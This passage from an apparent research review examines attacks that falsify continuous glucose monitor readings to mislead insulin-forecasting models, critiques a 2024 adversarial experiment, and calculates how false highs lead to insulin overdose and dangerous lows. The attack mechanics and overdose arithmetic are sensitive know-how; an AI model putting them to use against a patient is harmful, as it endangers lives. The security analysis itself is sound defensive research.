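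The need to stay near the victim makes an attack harder, since passing them in the street is usually not enough. A CGM that reports every five minutes sends six readings in half an hour, and an attacker may have to falsify most of them to keep a forecast high. During the Imperial College attack, true readings reappeared whenever the attack lapsed. The attacker also has to know which devices the victim uses, understand those devices and want to harm that particular person. Most criminals want money, and they earn none by falsifying a single patient's glucose reading.

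### Replies to the doubts

An attack that feeds false glucose readings to an app could easily pass for an accident, so the lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence than it seems that none have happened. The app's log would show high glucose, then a dose of insulin, then a low, and a doctor reading it would probably suspect a bad sensor or a miscalculated bolus. A pump that delivers insulin nobody requested leaves a more obvious trace, so the lack of reports is better evidence that pumps haven't been attacked in this way.

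Having to stay within radio range is also less of a barrier for the people most likely to have a personal motive, such as relatives, colleagues and carers, than it is for strangers. Elnawawy and colleagues note that insiders could carry out attacks that require local access. Someone that close might have simpler ways to do harm, such as pressing the pump's buttons, but a false reading would make an insulin overdose look like a device error.

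An attacker who broke into a cloud service would not need to be near any patient, and a single attack could reach every user of that service. The motive could be extortion of the company rather than hatred of a patient. In September 2026 the Thai news outlet Post Today counted at least ten medical technology companies attacked that year, with computer outages, leaked health data and effects on patients' treatment. Those attacks show that intruders can get into such companies, but altering glucose values would be a further step. A mass attack would be harder to hide than an attack on one person, since many users of the same app would have low blood sugar at about the same time.

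An attacker might spend heavily to reach a single high-profile patient. Elnawawy and colleagues cite the former US vice president Dick Cheney, who revealed in 2013 that the wireless function of his heart implant had been disabled for fear that someone would use it to kill him. His implant could work without the wireless link, but a CGM needs one to send readings to the phone or pump.

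## The 2024 experiment on a glucose prediction model

Elnawawy and colleagues ran the main test of whether false readings can push a forecast into the high range, in a paper that also surveyed 20 medical devices. They altered the CGM readings fed to a public glucose prediction model and counted how often it then predicted high glucose for people whose glucose was normal or low. It often did, and for one patient almost every time. But the altered readings were themselves high, which makes the result less surprising.

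### The model

DreaMed's algorithm is unpublished, so the researchers substituted an LSTM-based model that Rubin-Falcone, Fox and Wiens had entered in a glucose-forecasting competition and described in *Deep Residual Time-Series Forecasting* (2020). Elnawawy and colleagues note that d-Nav, an insulin-dosing system cleared in the US, also uses an LSTM. The resemblance is loose because two LSTMs can differ in their inputs, their training and how their output is used. The results apply directly to the 2020 model and only by analogy to commercial products.

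The model takes seven inputs at each five-minute step: the CGM reading, any finger-stick reading, bolus insulin, carbohydrate, two numbers that encode the time of day, and a marker for missing CGM values. It passes them through seven blocks in turn. Each block contains a bidirectional LSTM, which works through the window both forwards and backwards. The block produces a partial forecast and also a reconstruction of the glucose readings it received. The model subtracts the reconstruction and hands what is left to the next block:

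glucose input to next block = glucose input − reconstruction

final forecast = sum of the seven partial forecasts

Each block therefore processes what the earlier blocks left unexplained. The published version does this separately for six window lengths, from 1 to 3.5 hours, and takes the median of the six forecasts.

Rubin-Falcone and colleagues first trained the model on records from about 100 people in another dataset and the six people in the 2018 half of OhioT1DM. They then trained it on records from the six people in the 2020 half together, and finally on each of those six alone. Elnawawy and colleagues attacked seven models, one for each of those six people and one trained on all six.

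Without an attacker, the model almost never made the error that the attacks were meant to cause, which was a forecast too high that could prompt insulin the person does not need. Rubin-Falcone and colleagues checked this with a Clarke error grid, which sorts forecasts by the treatment each would lead to. About 99% of the forecasts would have led to appropriate treatment, and only three, or 0.02%, were in the grid's region for this error.

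Like the LSTM in *MetaboNet-Bench*, the model gets most of its accuracy from the glucose readings. Adding insulin, carbohydrate and the other inputs to the LSTM version cut its 30-minute RMSE only from 20.1 to 18.9 mg/dL. The attacker leaves the true meal and insulin entries unchanged, but they probably do little to counteract false glucose values.

### The patients and the limits on the attacker

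Five of the six people were men and one was a woman, according to Marling and Bunescu. Each person had about 10,000 CGM readings for training and 2,500 later readings for testing.

The attacker could change only the CGM readings, keeping them between 125 and 499 mg/dL in the fasting attack and between 180 and 499 mg/dL in the after-meal attack. An attack succeeded when the forecast was also above the same lower limit. The paper does not describe sorting the records by when people had eaten, so the two attacks appear to be the same attack run with different limits. If so, the after-meal figures do not show how the model behaves after real meals.

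About 15% of the CGM values in the data are missing, and the model's developers filled each gap with a zero and marked it as missing. Elnawawy and colleagues added a rule linking the glucose value to that marker, so that the model would not treat a gap as a glucose reading of zero.

### How the toolkit finds false readings

The researchers chose the false values with a free toolkit from IBM Research. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit, which is designed for data that must follow strict rules. For example, a careless change may stop a computer program from working, or make a total no longer match the numbers that make it up.

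URET treats the attack as a search for a route. Each point on the map is one version of the input, and each road is one permitted change, such as replacing a glucose reading with a higher one. Starting from the real input, the toolkit repeats four steps:

1. It lists the changes that the user's rules allow.
2. It scores or estimates how far each change would move the model towards the wanted result.
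3. It applies the most promising changes and adjusts any linked values.
4. It stops if the model now gives the wanted result, or if it has used up its allowance of changes.

Suppose a window holds 12 readings near 100 mg/dL, and the toolkit may replace any of them with one of ten higher values, giving 120 possible single changes. The most thorough setting runs the model on all 120, keeps the best three, and tries another change on each. Three rounds would take up to 840 runs of the model. Faster settings use earlier examples to select changes likely to help, or pick changes at random, and they usually succeed less often.

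Those numbers are only an illustration. Elnawawy and colleagues released their code, but their 2024 paper does not include the settings they used or the limit they set on changes.

An attacker without access to the victim's model would have to search for effective false readings on a substitute, and those readings might not work as well on the real model. Eykholt and colleagues tested a similar transfer by disguising malicious programs to get past an open-source detector and then submitting them to more than 60 antivirus products. The average detection rate fell from 82% to 58%, so the disguises partly worked on those products too. Elnawawy and colleagues searched on the same model they attacked, so their success rates do not account for any such loss.

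### What happened to the forecasts

Before the attack, the seven models had an average RMSE of about 18.3 mg/dL, and the worst model had about 21. The average is close to the 18.2 that Rubin-Falcone and colleagues reported at 30 minutes and far from their 31.7 at 60 minutes, so the attack probably targeted 30-minute forecasts. The error rose under attack and was consistently higher with the after-meal limits than with the fasting ones. The paper shows the size of the rise only in a chart.

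The rise in RMSE reveals little on its own. The measure compares each forecast with the patient's real glucose, and a forecast made from much higher readings will naturally be a long way off. The success rates are more useful:

| Change in the forecast | Limits used | Hardest patient to attack | Easiest patient to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to high | Fasting | 67.4% (patient 2) | 100% (patient 5) |
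| Normal to high | After a meal | 44.2% (patient 2) | 97.9% (patient 5) |
| Low to high | Fasting | 72.4% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |
| Low to high | After a meal | 28.0% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |

On average, the attack worked about as well when the patient's glucose was low as when it was normal. Elnawawy and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack is robust, but the results may be similar simply because the false readings had to fall in the same range whatever the real reading was.

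The attack succeeded more often with the fasting limits. The researchers attribute this to the smaller change required, which is plausible.

The low-to-high rates are the most alarming but are based on the least data. Rubin-Falcone and colleagues counted 322 cases in the test data where glucose was about to go from normal to low, compared with 868 where it was about to go high. Neighbouring readings also come from the same episode, so one patient's rate could depend on a few episodes of low glucose.

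### Why some patients were harder to attack

Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that the differences arise because some patients have a "rich history" that makes their models more robust. They did not test this hypothesis.

The idea has little support if a rich history means more data. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) list the number of training readings for each person in OhioT1DM in *AWD-stacking*. The six people from 2020 had between 9,080 and 12,150, so the longest record was only about a third longer than the shortest. The personal models also apparently began with the same training on about 100 other people, which would have made differences in personal history matter less.

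The amount of training data per patient may even contradict the hypothesis. Elnawawy and colleagues number the patients without giving their dataset IDs. If the numbers follow the dataset's order, patient 2, who was the hardest to attack from normal glucose, had the fewest training readings of the six, and patient 5, who was the easiest, had about 1,800 more. A shorter record could still be more varied, but nobody has measured that.

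A later study points to a different explanation. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, ran the attack on the six people from 2018 and again found that some were much harder to attack than others. They then scored the risk at each moment for all 12 people:

risk = severity × (forecast without attack − forecast under attack)²

The severity was 64 if the attack turned a low forecast into a high one and 32 if it turned a normal forecast into a high one. The researchers had no access to clinical specialists and chose these numbers themselves. When they grouped the 12 people by how their risk scores changed over time, three fell into the less vulnerable group. Two of those three had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal glucose readings. The person with the lowest ratio was in the more vulnerable group.

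This pattern may arise because a model trained on someone whose glucose is rarely high learns that high readings soon come back down, so it gives a lower forecast after a false high. If so, the same tendency that helps the model resist the attack might also make it underestimate a real high. People whose glucose is already hard to control would also be easier to attack.

The evidence for this is limited because one group has only three people and the other nine. The grouping also depends on the measure. Patient 3 had the lowest success rate in the 2024 table, 28.0%, but Elnawawy and colleagues put that patient in the more vulnerable group in 2025.

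The success of this attack also varied by patient. With the after-meal limits, it ranged from under a third of attempts to all of them, even though the toolkit and limits were the same for everyone. A manufacturer that tested its model on one or two patients, or looked only at an average, could badly misjudge the risk to others. The cause of the differences remains unknown.

### False data or a weakness in the model

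The limits on the false readings determined much of the outcome. In the after-meal attack, every altered reading was at least 180 mg/dL, and success meant a forecast above 180. A program that simply repeated the latest reading as its forecast would have given a high forecast essentially every time the attacker altered that reading. The neural network was sometimes harder to mislead. For patient 2, 55.8% of the forecasts that had been normal before the attack stayed out of the high range.

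Elnawawy and colleagues describe evasion attacks as making "slight perturbations" to the data, but the limits they set allowed slight changes only when the patient's glucose was already close to the high range.

The paper reports no control that would show how much the search itself contributed to the attack's success. The researchers could have replaced the same readings with a constant 200 mg/dL, or with random values from the permitted range, and compared the success rates. If URET had done no better, the high readings alone would explain the result, while a much higher success rate would suggest a weakness specific to the model.

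The failures are harder to explain than the successes. The toolkit could use values up to 499 mg/dL, and a working model has to forecast high glucose after a long run of readings at 300 mg/dL, because that forecast is right if the readings are true. One likely explanation is that the toolkit changed only some of the readings in each window, leaving a few high values among many normal ones. The paper does not report how many readings were changed. Elnawawy and colleagues write that finding the shortest attack and the smallest changes that work "requires careful consideration".

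The published success rates could therefore be too low for an attacker who falsifies a whole window of readings. They could also be too high for an attack on a live system, because the limits described in the paper did not require each false reading to keep the same value from one forecast to the next, or successive readings to change at a realistic speed.

Despite these objections, the experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that this model could not reliably reject false readings. The meal, insulin and finger-stick entries stayed true throughout, yet falsely high CGM readings alone pushed more than two-thirds of fasting forecasts into the high range, even for the patients who were hardest to attack. The second premise of the argument, that plausible changes can move the prediction, therefore holds for this model if a plausible change only has to stay within a range. The experiment does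 not show that the model turns small errors into large ones. Testing that would require false readings much closer to the real ones.

### From a high forecast to an overdose

A successful attack did not necessarily produce a forecast that would lead to much insulin. With a target of 110 mg/dL and a correction factor of 50, and no insulin still active, the standard formula gives these doses:

| Forecast | Correction dose | Success with fasting limits? | Success with after-meal limits? |
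|---|---|---|---|
| 126 mg/dL | 0.3 units | Yes | No |
| 181 mg/dL | 1.4 units | Yes | Yes |
| 300 mg/dL | 3.8 units | Yes | Yes |

The fasting attack had the highest success rates, but its criterion for success was also the easiest to meet. Glucose levels from 125 to 180 mg/dL are within the usual target range for people who wear a sensor, and many of them would not take a correction dose at those levels. The after-meal rates are a better guide to the danger, but they do not measure how far above 180 mg/dL the forecasts went, and the size of the dose depends on that.

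A small rise can still matter if the patient's glucose is low. Someone at 55 mg/dL needs carbohydrate soon. A forecast of 126 mg/dL would add only 0.3 units of insulin, but it would also make the low look normal, so the patient might not treat it.

The paper also doesn't report how often forecasts would have counted as successes without an attack. The models' typical error was about 18 mg/dL, so a patient with a fasting glucose of 115 mg/dL will sometimes get a forecast above 125 anyway. This makes some of the normal-to-high successes hard to interpret. The low-to-high results are the clearest evidence that the false readings caused the change, because the error grid suggests that such large errors were very rare without an attack, but these results come from fewer cases.

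Elnawawy and colleagues write that the errors would cause "a potentially fatal insulin overdose", but this is a prediction, because their experiment tested only the glucose forecast. The model they attacked does not recommend insulin, and they did not add a dosing formula, subtract insulin still active or apply a maximum dose. They did not track what would happen to glucose in any real or simulated patient. The experiment also left out the patient's approval of the dose before the pump delivers it, a step they included when they described the same kind of system in 2025.

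### The Bluetooth attack

The researchers assumed the Bluetooth step instead of carrying it out, although they wrote in the paper's summary that they "demonstrated an attack" in which the attacker compromises the link between the CGM and the app. In their conference slides, Elnawawy and colleagues credit BLURtooth to a 2022 paper by Kasper Rasmussen.

The researchers assume that an attacker can change the glucose readings. They justify this by noting that others have demonstrated such attacks and that products such as One Drop and WellDoc BlueStar send readings over Bluetooth. Neither fact shows that an attacker could change the readings on those products, since a device can use Bluetooth without being vulnerable to BLURtooth. The experiment's success rates therefore measure the chance of changing a forecast once an attacker controls the readings, not the chance that an attack on a patient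 would succeed.

Elnawawy and colleagues later built on this approach in *ROAST*, again altering CGM readings from OhioT1DM, alongside heart data from two other collections. The glucose results from 2024, 2025 and 2026 therefore all depend on the same 12 people, and all began with edits to stored records.

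## Whether machine learning makes false readings more dangerous

The 2024 experiment did not establish how much the neural network contributed to the false forecasts. Machine learning adds to the danger only if a model turns the same false readings into a larger dose than the correction formula would, or if it lets an attacker do harm with changes too small to notice.

### How much a dose changes with a reading

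Sensitivity is the change in an output divided by the change in the input that caused it. The correction formula divides glucose by the correction factor, so its sensitivity is 1 divided by that factor. At a factor of 50, each 1 mg/dL of false increase in the reading adds 0.02 units of insulin to the dose, whether the reading is 150 or 350 and regardless of how glucose changed in the past hour. A manufacturer can therefore calculate in advance how much insulin a given error could add.

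A forecasting model can respond by a different amount to each glucose reading it takes as input. Suppose an app puts the forecast into the correction formula in place of the current reading. If the forecast rises by 1 mg/dL for each 1 mg/dL of false glucose, the patient gets the same extra insulin as if the app had put the false reading into the formula directly. The model amplifies the error if the forecast rises by more than that, and dampens it if the forecast rises by less.

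The straight-line forecast described earlier has fixed sensitivities of +3 to the latest reading and −2 to the one 15 minutes before. These add up to 1, so the forecast passes on a constant error unchanged, but it multiplies a false trend by five.

A neural network's sensitivity to each glucose reading changes with the input. The gates in an LSTM depend on the readings, so the latest reading may affect the prediction much more during a steep rise after dinner than on a steady night. Developers can measure the sensitivities at any one input, but they can't test every possible input. A low RMSE doesn't rule out unusually high sensitivity at some inputs, because it averages errors over ordinary records, and an attacker can look for those inputs.

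### A worked example of the gradient attack

The gradient is the list of a model's sensitivities at one particular input. The fast gradient sign method moves every reading by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the forecast, so the effects add up:

rise in forecast ≈ ε × (sum of the sensitivities, ignoring minus signs)

Here is an invented example with three readings, a true glucose of 110 mg/dL throughout and ε set to 5:

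| Reading | True value | Sensitivity | False value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes ago | 110 | −0.2 | 105 |
| 15 minutes ago | 110 | −0.6 | 105 |
| Now | 110 | +1.6 | 115 |

The forecast rises by about 5 × (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.6), or 12 mg/dL. Adding 5 to all three readings would have raised it by only 4. At a correction factor of 50, the crafted readings add 0.24 units to a dose based on the forecast. They add 0.1 units to a dose based on the formula, which uses only the false reading of 115. Using the model more than doubles the dosing error, but the extra 0.14 units would matter to very few people.

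Larger changes would do more, but the estimate also becomes less reliable, because the sensitivities shift as the readings move.

### Attacks on a neural insulin controller

Kashyap and colleagues provided early evidence that small changes to the inputs can mislead a neural network that controls insulin. Because they knew every weight in the network, they could write it as a set of linear constraints and use an optimiser to search its 74 glucose and insulin inputs for attacks. The same method could also prove a small network safe against changes of a given size, because the optimiser can show that no attack exists within that limit.

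The total of about 7,000 successful attacks comes from the paper's introduction. The detailed results add up to 5,491 successes in 569,080 attempts, or about 1%, and the time of under a second is for each attack. The main tests used 201 sets of inputs:

| Inputs changed | Largest change to each | Rise in output required | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 293 of 14,874 (2.0%) |
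| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2,369 of 542,901 (0.4%) |
| All 74 | 5 | 20 | 201 of 201 (100%) |

In a separate test on one case with a normal output of 204, the optimiser had to raise the output to at least 210 while changing inputs by no more than 5. No single input was enough, and only 13 of the 2,701 possible pairs worked, so an attacker who can alter just one or two values would usually fail.

Kashyap and colleagues call the output an insulin dose, but it typically lies between 100 and 300, and they describe overdoses in mg/dL. They also give ranges of 0 to 0.3 for glucose and 100 to 300 for insulin, so they seem to have swapped the labels. The output was probably on a glucose scale. If so, changing each glucose reading by no more than 5 mg/dL raised the output by at least 20 in every case.

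That would be a fourfold amplification, but the glucose readings may not account for all of it. The optimiser could also set each insulin value anywhere from 0 to 0.3, apparently its whole normal range. An attacker who controls only the sensor could not do this.

An attacker would need to falsify only one new glucose reading every five minutes to make the whole glucose history false after three hours, because each reading stays in the window for that long. Kashyap and colleagues considered an attack on all 74 inputs impractical because it would take 74 false values every five minutes, which overstates the work for the glucose readings. Choosing values that keep working as they age is harder, because a reading that should be slightly high when it is new might need to be slightly low an hour later, and the attacker cannot go back and change it.

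### Crafted changes and random error

Glucose sensors make errors all the time, and forecasting models generally cope with them. *Managing Exercise-Related Glycemic Events in Type 1 Diabetes* added random errors of 5% to 20% to CGM readings just before its models made predictions. It scored the models by how often they ranked a case that led to a high or low above one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even with 20% error, the score fell by less than 0.12 for seven of the eight kinds of event and by 0.216 for the eighth, glucose of 250 mg/dL or more during exercise.

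Random errors partly cancel out, since some push the forecast up and others push it down. A gradient attack makes every change push the forecast in the same direction. If a model gave equal weight to 36 readings, a crafted set of changes would move the forecast about six times (the square root of 36) as far as typical random changes of the same size. Forecasting models rely mostly on the last few readings, so the actual gap is smaller.

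Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared the effects of random noise and gradient attacks on neural safety monitors, which label each insulin command safe or unsafe before it reaches the pump. They tested the monitors on two simulated insulin systems with 20 patient profiles. Gradient attacks changed more of the monitors' labels than random noise did. In one case, a tiny change switched a label from "unsafe" with 93.39% confidence to "safe" with 99.98% confidence. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the attacks altered both the readings and the insulin commands, while the noise affected only the readings.

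When Zhou and colleagues designed the attacks on a substitute network, without knowing the monitor's weights, they changed at most 23% of the LSTM monitor's labels, about half the rate they achieved with full knowledge. They also trained the networks with a penalty for breaking written safety rules, such as the rule that insulin should stop when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. After this training, gradient attacks changed up to 54.2% fewer labels on average.

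Zhou and colleagues also built a monitor from the written rules alone. On unaltered data from one of the simulated systems, it was 87% accurate, compared with 98% for the LSTM. They did not test it under attack, so we can't tell from the study whether the rules would have resisted attacks better than the networks.

### Why insulin and meal records offer little protection

A false reading often conflicts with a patient's other data. If someone last ate six hours ago and still has insulin working, a sudden reading of 250 mg/dL is suspicious. But accurate meal and insulin records can help only if they meaningfully affect the forecast.

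Shakeri (2025), in *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon*, argues that they usually have very little. The paper compares two models of the same design:

gain = error with glucose alone − error with insulin, meals and other data added

Shakeri estimates from the published research that this gain is 5% to 10% of the error for 30-minute forecasts and 10% to 20% for 60-minute ones. In one of the cited studies, Zhu and colleagues found that glucose and the time of day accounted for over 90% of the total input importance in their model on the OhioT1DM dataset. Removing insulin, meals and exercise from the inputs slightly reduced the model's error, by about 0.3 mg/dL.

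Shakeri also cites a model by Borle and colleagues that had an average error of 48.65 mg/dL, compared with 52 mg/dL for always predicting each patient's mean. This is weaker evidence because the baseline did not use recent glucose readings.

Part of the explanation is that glucose changes slowly. The recent trend predicts the next half-hour quite well, so a network can score well in training while using little else. The other records are less reliable. According to Shakeri, meal times in diaries are often off by 15 to 30 minutes, and carbohydrate estimates can be wrong by 20% to 40%. The effect of a given insulin dose also varies between people and from day to day in the same person.

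Researchers can test a model's use of insulin more directly by changing only the insulin input. Namazi and Shakeri tested seven models this way, and six reversed the effect of basal insulin, treating it as if it raised glucose. The seventh, DLinear, forecasts glucose from past glucose alone, so insulin could not affect its forecast.

The problem also occurs outside neural networks. ARIMAX, a conventional statistical model among the other six, got the direction of basal changes right only 4.7% of the time, although it was the best of the seven at predicting the direction of a bolus's effect.

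In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) found a similar fault using records from 25 people. When glucose was 180 mg/dL or higher, they added a 2-unit correction bolus to the input and counted how often the forecast correctly fell or stayed the same. A transformer passed this test 41% of the time, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) 11% and an LSTM 1%. An equation based on physiology passed every time because its form guarantees that result, but it was less accurate overall.

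Zhang and colleagues also trained a network to fit both the equation and the data. It passed 85% of the time, and its errors were close to those of the ordinary networks. But the 2-unit bolus typically lowered its 60-minute forecast by only 3.9 mg/dL. At a correction factor of 50, that much insulin would eventually lower glucose by 100 mg/dL, though mostly after the first hour. The forecasts responded better to carbohydrate. When the researchers added it while glucose was low, nearly every forecast from every model moved in the right direction.

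A model can have this kind of fault and still score well on accuracy. In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) trained two LSTMs on data from one OhioT1DM patient. Their 30-minute RMSEs were 21.43 and 21.67 mg/dL, but the slightly more accurate model forecast higher glucose when given more insulin. The researchers then used each model to choose correction doses after five meals, picking the dose whose forecast came closest to a target. The faulty model never recommended any insulin, even when glucose stayed high for hours.

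With this way of choosing doses, the fault might protect a patient from false high readings, since the software would still recommend no insulin. At low glucose the fault could be dangerous, because the software might recommend insulin as a way to raise glucose, and something else would have to block the dose.

None of these studies used false glucose readings, but together they suggest that a forecasting model's other inputs would do little to correct for one. Accurate insulin and meal records barely affect many of the forecasts, and in some models the record of a recent dose would push the forecast up further.

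Having more data mostly doesn't help a model detect readings that make no sense, though people might expect it to. This doesn't make the model worse than the correction formula, which never checks a reading against meals either.

### Whether to blame the model or the data

Some researchers treat the neural network as a separate weakness. Elnawawy and colleagues (2025) defend it with a detector that screens readings before the network uses them. Kashyap and colleagues argue that attacks designed for conventional controllers don't carry over directly to neural networks, which have far more possible states and many layers between input and output.

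Venugopalan and colleagues designed GlucOS on the assumption that a neural dosing model might be malicious, so a simpler controller limits the model's doses. They wrote in 2024 that no automated insulin delivery system used deep neural networks, because outsiders can't easily check how such a network reaches a result and a wrong prediction could kill a patient.

The opposing argument is that any controller will fail on false data, so security should focus on the readings. OpenAPS, which uses no neural network, also gave more insulin when Bird and colleagues fed it false readings. Kashyap and colleagues themselves say that conventional controllers are vulnerable to false values. For GlucOS, Venugopalan and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the sensor. Their simpler controller uses the same readings as the neural network, so a false high reading could raise both the dose and the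 limit on it.

Much of this disagreement depends on how far the attacker can move the readings. If the attacker can send a reading of 250 mg/dL when glucose is really 110, the formula recommends the same 2.8 unneeded units of insulin from that reading as it would from a model's forecast of 250, so removing the machine learning would not help.

If a check on the readings limits the attacker to changes of 10 mg/dL, the formula adds at most 0.2 units, while a model that amplifies crafted changes fivefold adds 1 unit. Machine learning therefore matters most in a system that already has good checks on its readings, because without them an attacker doesn't need to exploit the model.

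The 2024 experiment and the Imperial College sensor test replaced readings outright, so securing the data should come first against attacks like these. The evidence that the model itself adds danger comes from a controller that Kashyap and colleagues attacked with full knowledge of its weights, and from safety monitors that don't set doses. This evidence justifies testing whether each dosing model amplifies the effect of false readings, but it doesn't show that any commercial product has the problem.

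Developers may also be able to limit a model's sensitivity during training. In *Interventional Flow Matching* (2026), Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri measure how strongly a forecast responds to insulin and carbohydrate, and penalise responses that have the wrong sign or are implausibly large. They do not apply this penalty to past glucose readings, but a similar one might reduce the effect of a false trend. It could also make the model slower to react to a real trend.

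### The missing experiment

Researchers could settle the dispute directly by giving the same false readings to a formula and a model and comparing the doses. They would start with records in which glucose was normal or low and alter the readings by up to 5, 10, 20 and 50 mg/dL. Within each limit, they would try a constant offset, random errors and changes designed to mislead the model. Both methods would use the same target, correction factor and active insulin, and researchers would measure how many extra units of insulin each method recommended because of the false readings.

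The test should also include the straight-line forecast, because it too overreacts to false trends. If the neural network did no worse than the straight line, the danger would come from forecasting in general rather than from machine learning. The test would also have to keep each false reading at the same value from one forecast to the next, as in a real attack.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Zhou and colleagues came fairly close in 2022. They used limited changes and included both neural and rule-based methods, but they attacked only the neural ones and measured safety labels instead of doses. In 2026, Namazi and Shakeri compared the doses chosen by neural and conventional models, but they used only true glucose readings. Elnawawy and colleagues ran gradient attacks on a glucose forecaster the same year to test detectors.

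The OhioT1DM records, a published forecasting model and existing attack software would be enough for a first version of the experiment, which would not need patients or access to a real sensor.

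## What a false reading can do to a patient

A false glucose reading harms a patient only if it changes their treatment and nobody corrects the mistake in time. Researchers can't ethically give patients false readings to see what happens, so the evidence on both conditions comes from arithmetic, simulated patients, ordinary episodes of low glucose and commercial sensors that developed faults.

### From a false high to an overdose

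Take a patient whose glucose is steady at 90 mg/dL, with a target of 110 and a correction factor of 50. They need no insulin. If the app receives a reading of 150 instead, the correction formula gives:

dose = (150 − 110) / 50 = 0.8 units

Each unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, so 0.8 units lowers it from 90 to 50, a clinically serious low.

The correction factor makes no difference to where the patient ends up. The formula divides by it to set the dose, and each unit of insulin then lowers glucose by the same amount. If nothing else changes:

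final glucose = target − (false reading − true reading)

A young child with a correction factor of 200 would get 0.2 units for the same false reading, but their glucose would also fall to 50.

With a target of 110 mg/dL, an error of more than 40 takes glucose below 70, and an error of more than 56 takes it below 54. A higher target leaves more room for error. At 130, the 60 mg/dL error in the example would leave the patient at 70.

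The rule applies whenever the false reading is above the target, even if the patient's glucose is already low. Suppose glucose is 60 but the app receives 120. The formula yields a dose of only 0.2 units, but that still lowers the patient's glucose to 50.

The same rule applies when an app puts its forecast into the formula, except that the forecast error replaces the reading error. A typical 30-minute forecast error of 20 mg/dL would leave the patient at 90, which is harmless. In the 2024 experiment, a successful after-meal attack on a patient really at 65 meant an error of at least 115, for which the formula gives a final glucose below zero. Glucose can't fall that low, so something else would have to happen first, such as the patient eating, the body responding or a medical emergency.

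The overdose takes time to act. The table uses the insulin curve given earlier and assumes that glucose would otherwise have stayed at 90:

| False reading | Dose | Time until below 70 mg/dL | Time until below 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mg/dL | 0.8 units | 2 hours 50 minutes | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| 200 mg/dL | 1.8 units | 1 hour 30 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 250 mg/dL | 2.8 units | 1 hour 5 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |

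The outcome after the first dose depends on the later readings. If the attacker adds 60 mg/dL to every reading, the readings still fall as the insulin works. The app stops correcting when the reading reaches 110 mg/dL and the patient's glucose is really 50, so an automated system would leave the patient at the same glucose level as the single dose.

If the attacker sends 150 every time, the app's readings never show the insulin's effect. After four hours about 31% of the first dose is still active, so the formula subtracts 0.25 units and recommends another 0.55. Subtracting active insulin only slows the overdose in this case, since the two doses together would take the patient from 90 to about 22.

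### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out the body's defences against low glucose. As glucose falls, hormones such as adrenaline make the liver release sugar into the blood, so glucose will often end up higher than the formula predicts.

It also leaves out food. The simulated patient in the study by Bird and colleagues needed about 6 units for 75 grams of carbohydrate, or about one unit per 12.5 grams. At that rate, a 15-gram snack would more than cancel the 0.8-unit overdose. Cancelling 2.8 units would take 35 grams, and the patient would have to know to eat it.

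Insulin from an earlier dose could prevent the overdose. If one unit were still active, the formula would subtract it from the 0.8 units, and the recommended dose would be zero. A limit on the size of a dose could also block the larger corrections.

Exercise lowers the patient's glucose further, because active muscles take up glucose without needing insulin. The formula therefore predicts any one person's glucose poorly. It is more useful for showing which errors matter, since it can easily tolerate an error of 20 mg/dL but not one of 100 mg/dL.

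### How low glucose becomes an emergency

The usual thresholds correspond to changes in the body. According to *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*, the adrenaline response begins between 54 and 70 mg/dL, and people feel it as shaking, sweating or a racing heart. Below 54, the brain starts to run short of glucose. People become confused, which makes them less able to recognize the problem and treat it.

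The American Diabetes Association's professional practice committee, in *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), recommends that most adults who wear a CGM spend less than 4% of their time below 70 (about an hour a day) and less than 1% below 54 (about 15 minutes a day). An overdose that kept someone below 54 for two hours would exceed the limit for a whole week. For older adults, the goal is less than 1% below 70.

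Low glucose doesn't usually cause a seizure straight away. *Duration of Nocturnal Hypoglycemia Before Seizures* (Buckingham, Wilson and colleagues, 2008) describes four patients who had a seizure at night while wearing a CGM. Their sensors recorded glucose below about 60 mg/dL for 2.25 to 4 hours before the seizure. In the example with a false reading of 250, glucose falls below 60 after nearly an hour and a half. If the timing matched those four cases, a seizure would come roughly three and a half to five and a half hours after the dose, well within a night's sleep.

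Most long periods of low glucose don't lead to a seizure, but four cases are too few to show how often one does. The review *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* cites a 2010 study in which children and adults with type 1 diabetes had low glucose on 8.5% of nights, or about 31 nights a year, for an average of 81 minutes.

Severe episodes, in which people generally need someone else's help, are far less common. *Glycemic Outcomes Persist for up to 2 Years in Very Young Children* reports 0.90 severe episodes per 100 person-years among very young children using an automated insulin system. That rate comes from a single child, who was given a bolus by a parent or carer, did not eat, and then vomited. *Effectiveness of the flash glucose monitoring system in preventing severe hypoglycemic episodes* reports a rate of 11.7 per 100 person-years among people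 with type 1 diabetes at high risk.

These groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but there seem to be hundreds of nights with low glucose for every severe episode. This suggests that a false reading big enough to cause a low would not always put someone in hospital. In ordinary life, though, the sensor reports the low, and a pump may already have cut the insulin. During an attack, the sensor would report high glucose and the pump might give more insulin.

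In the closest simulation of continued overdosing, Venugopalan and colleagues multiplied every dose by ten for 21 virtual patients, and the patients' average time in hypoglycaemia rose from 0% to 100%. The researchers write that this would have killed real people, though the simulator calculates glucose, not survival. The result is an extreme case, because a false reading would rarely increase every dose tenfold.

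### Withheld insulin and silent alarms

A falsely low reading can push glucose too high, because an automated system reduces or stops insulin and a person may skip a dose or eat sugar they don't need. With the same numbers as before, 15 grams of carbohydrate would raise glucose by about 60 mg/dL. Someone whose glucose was actually 180 but who ate those 15 grams because their app showed 60 would rise to about 240, with no insulin on the way to bring it down.

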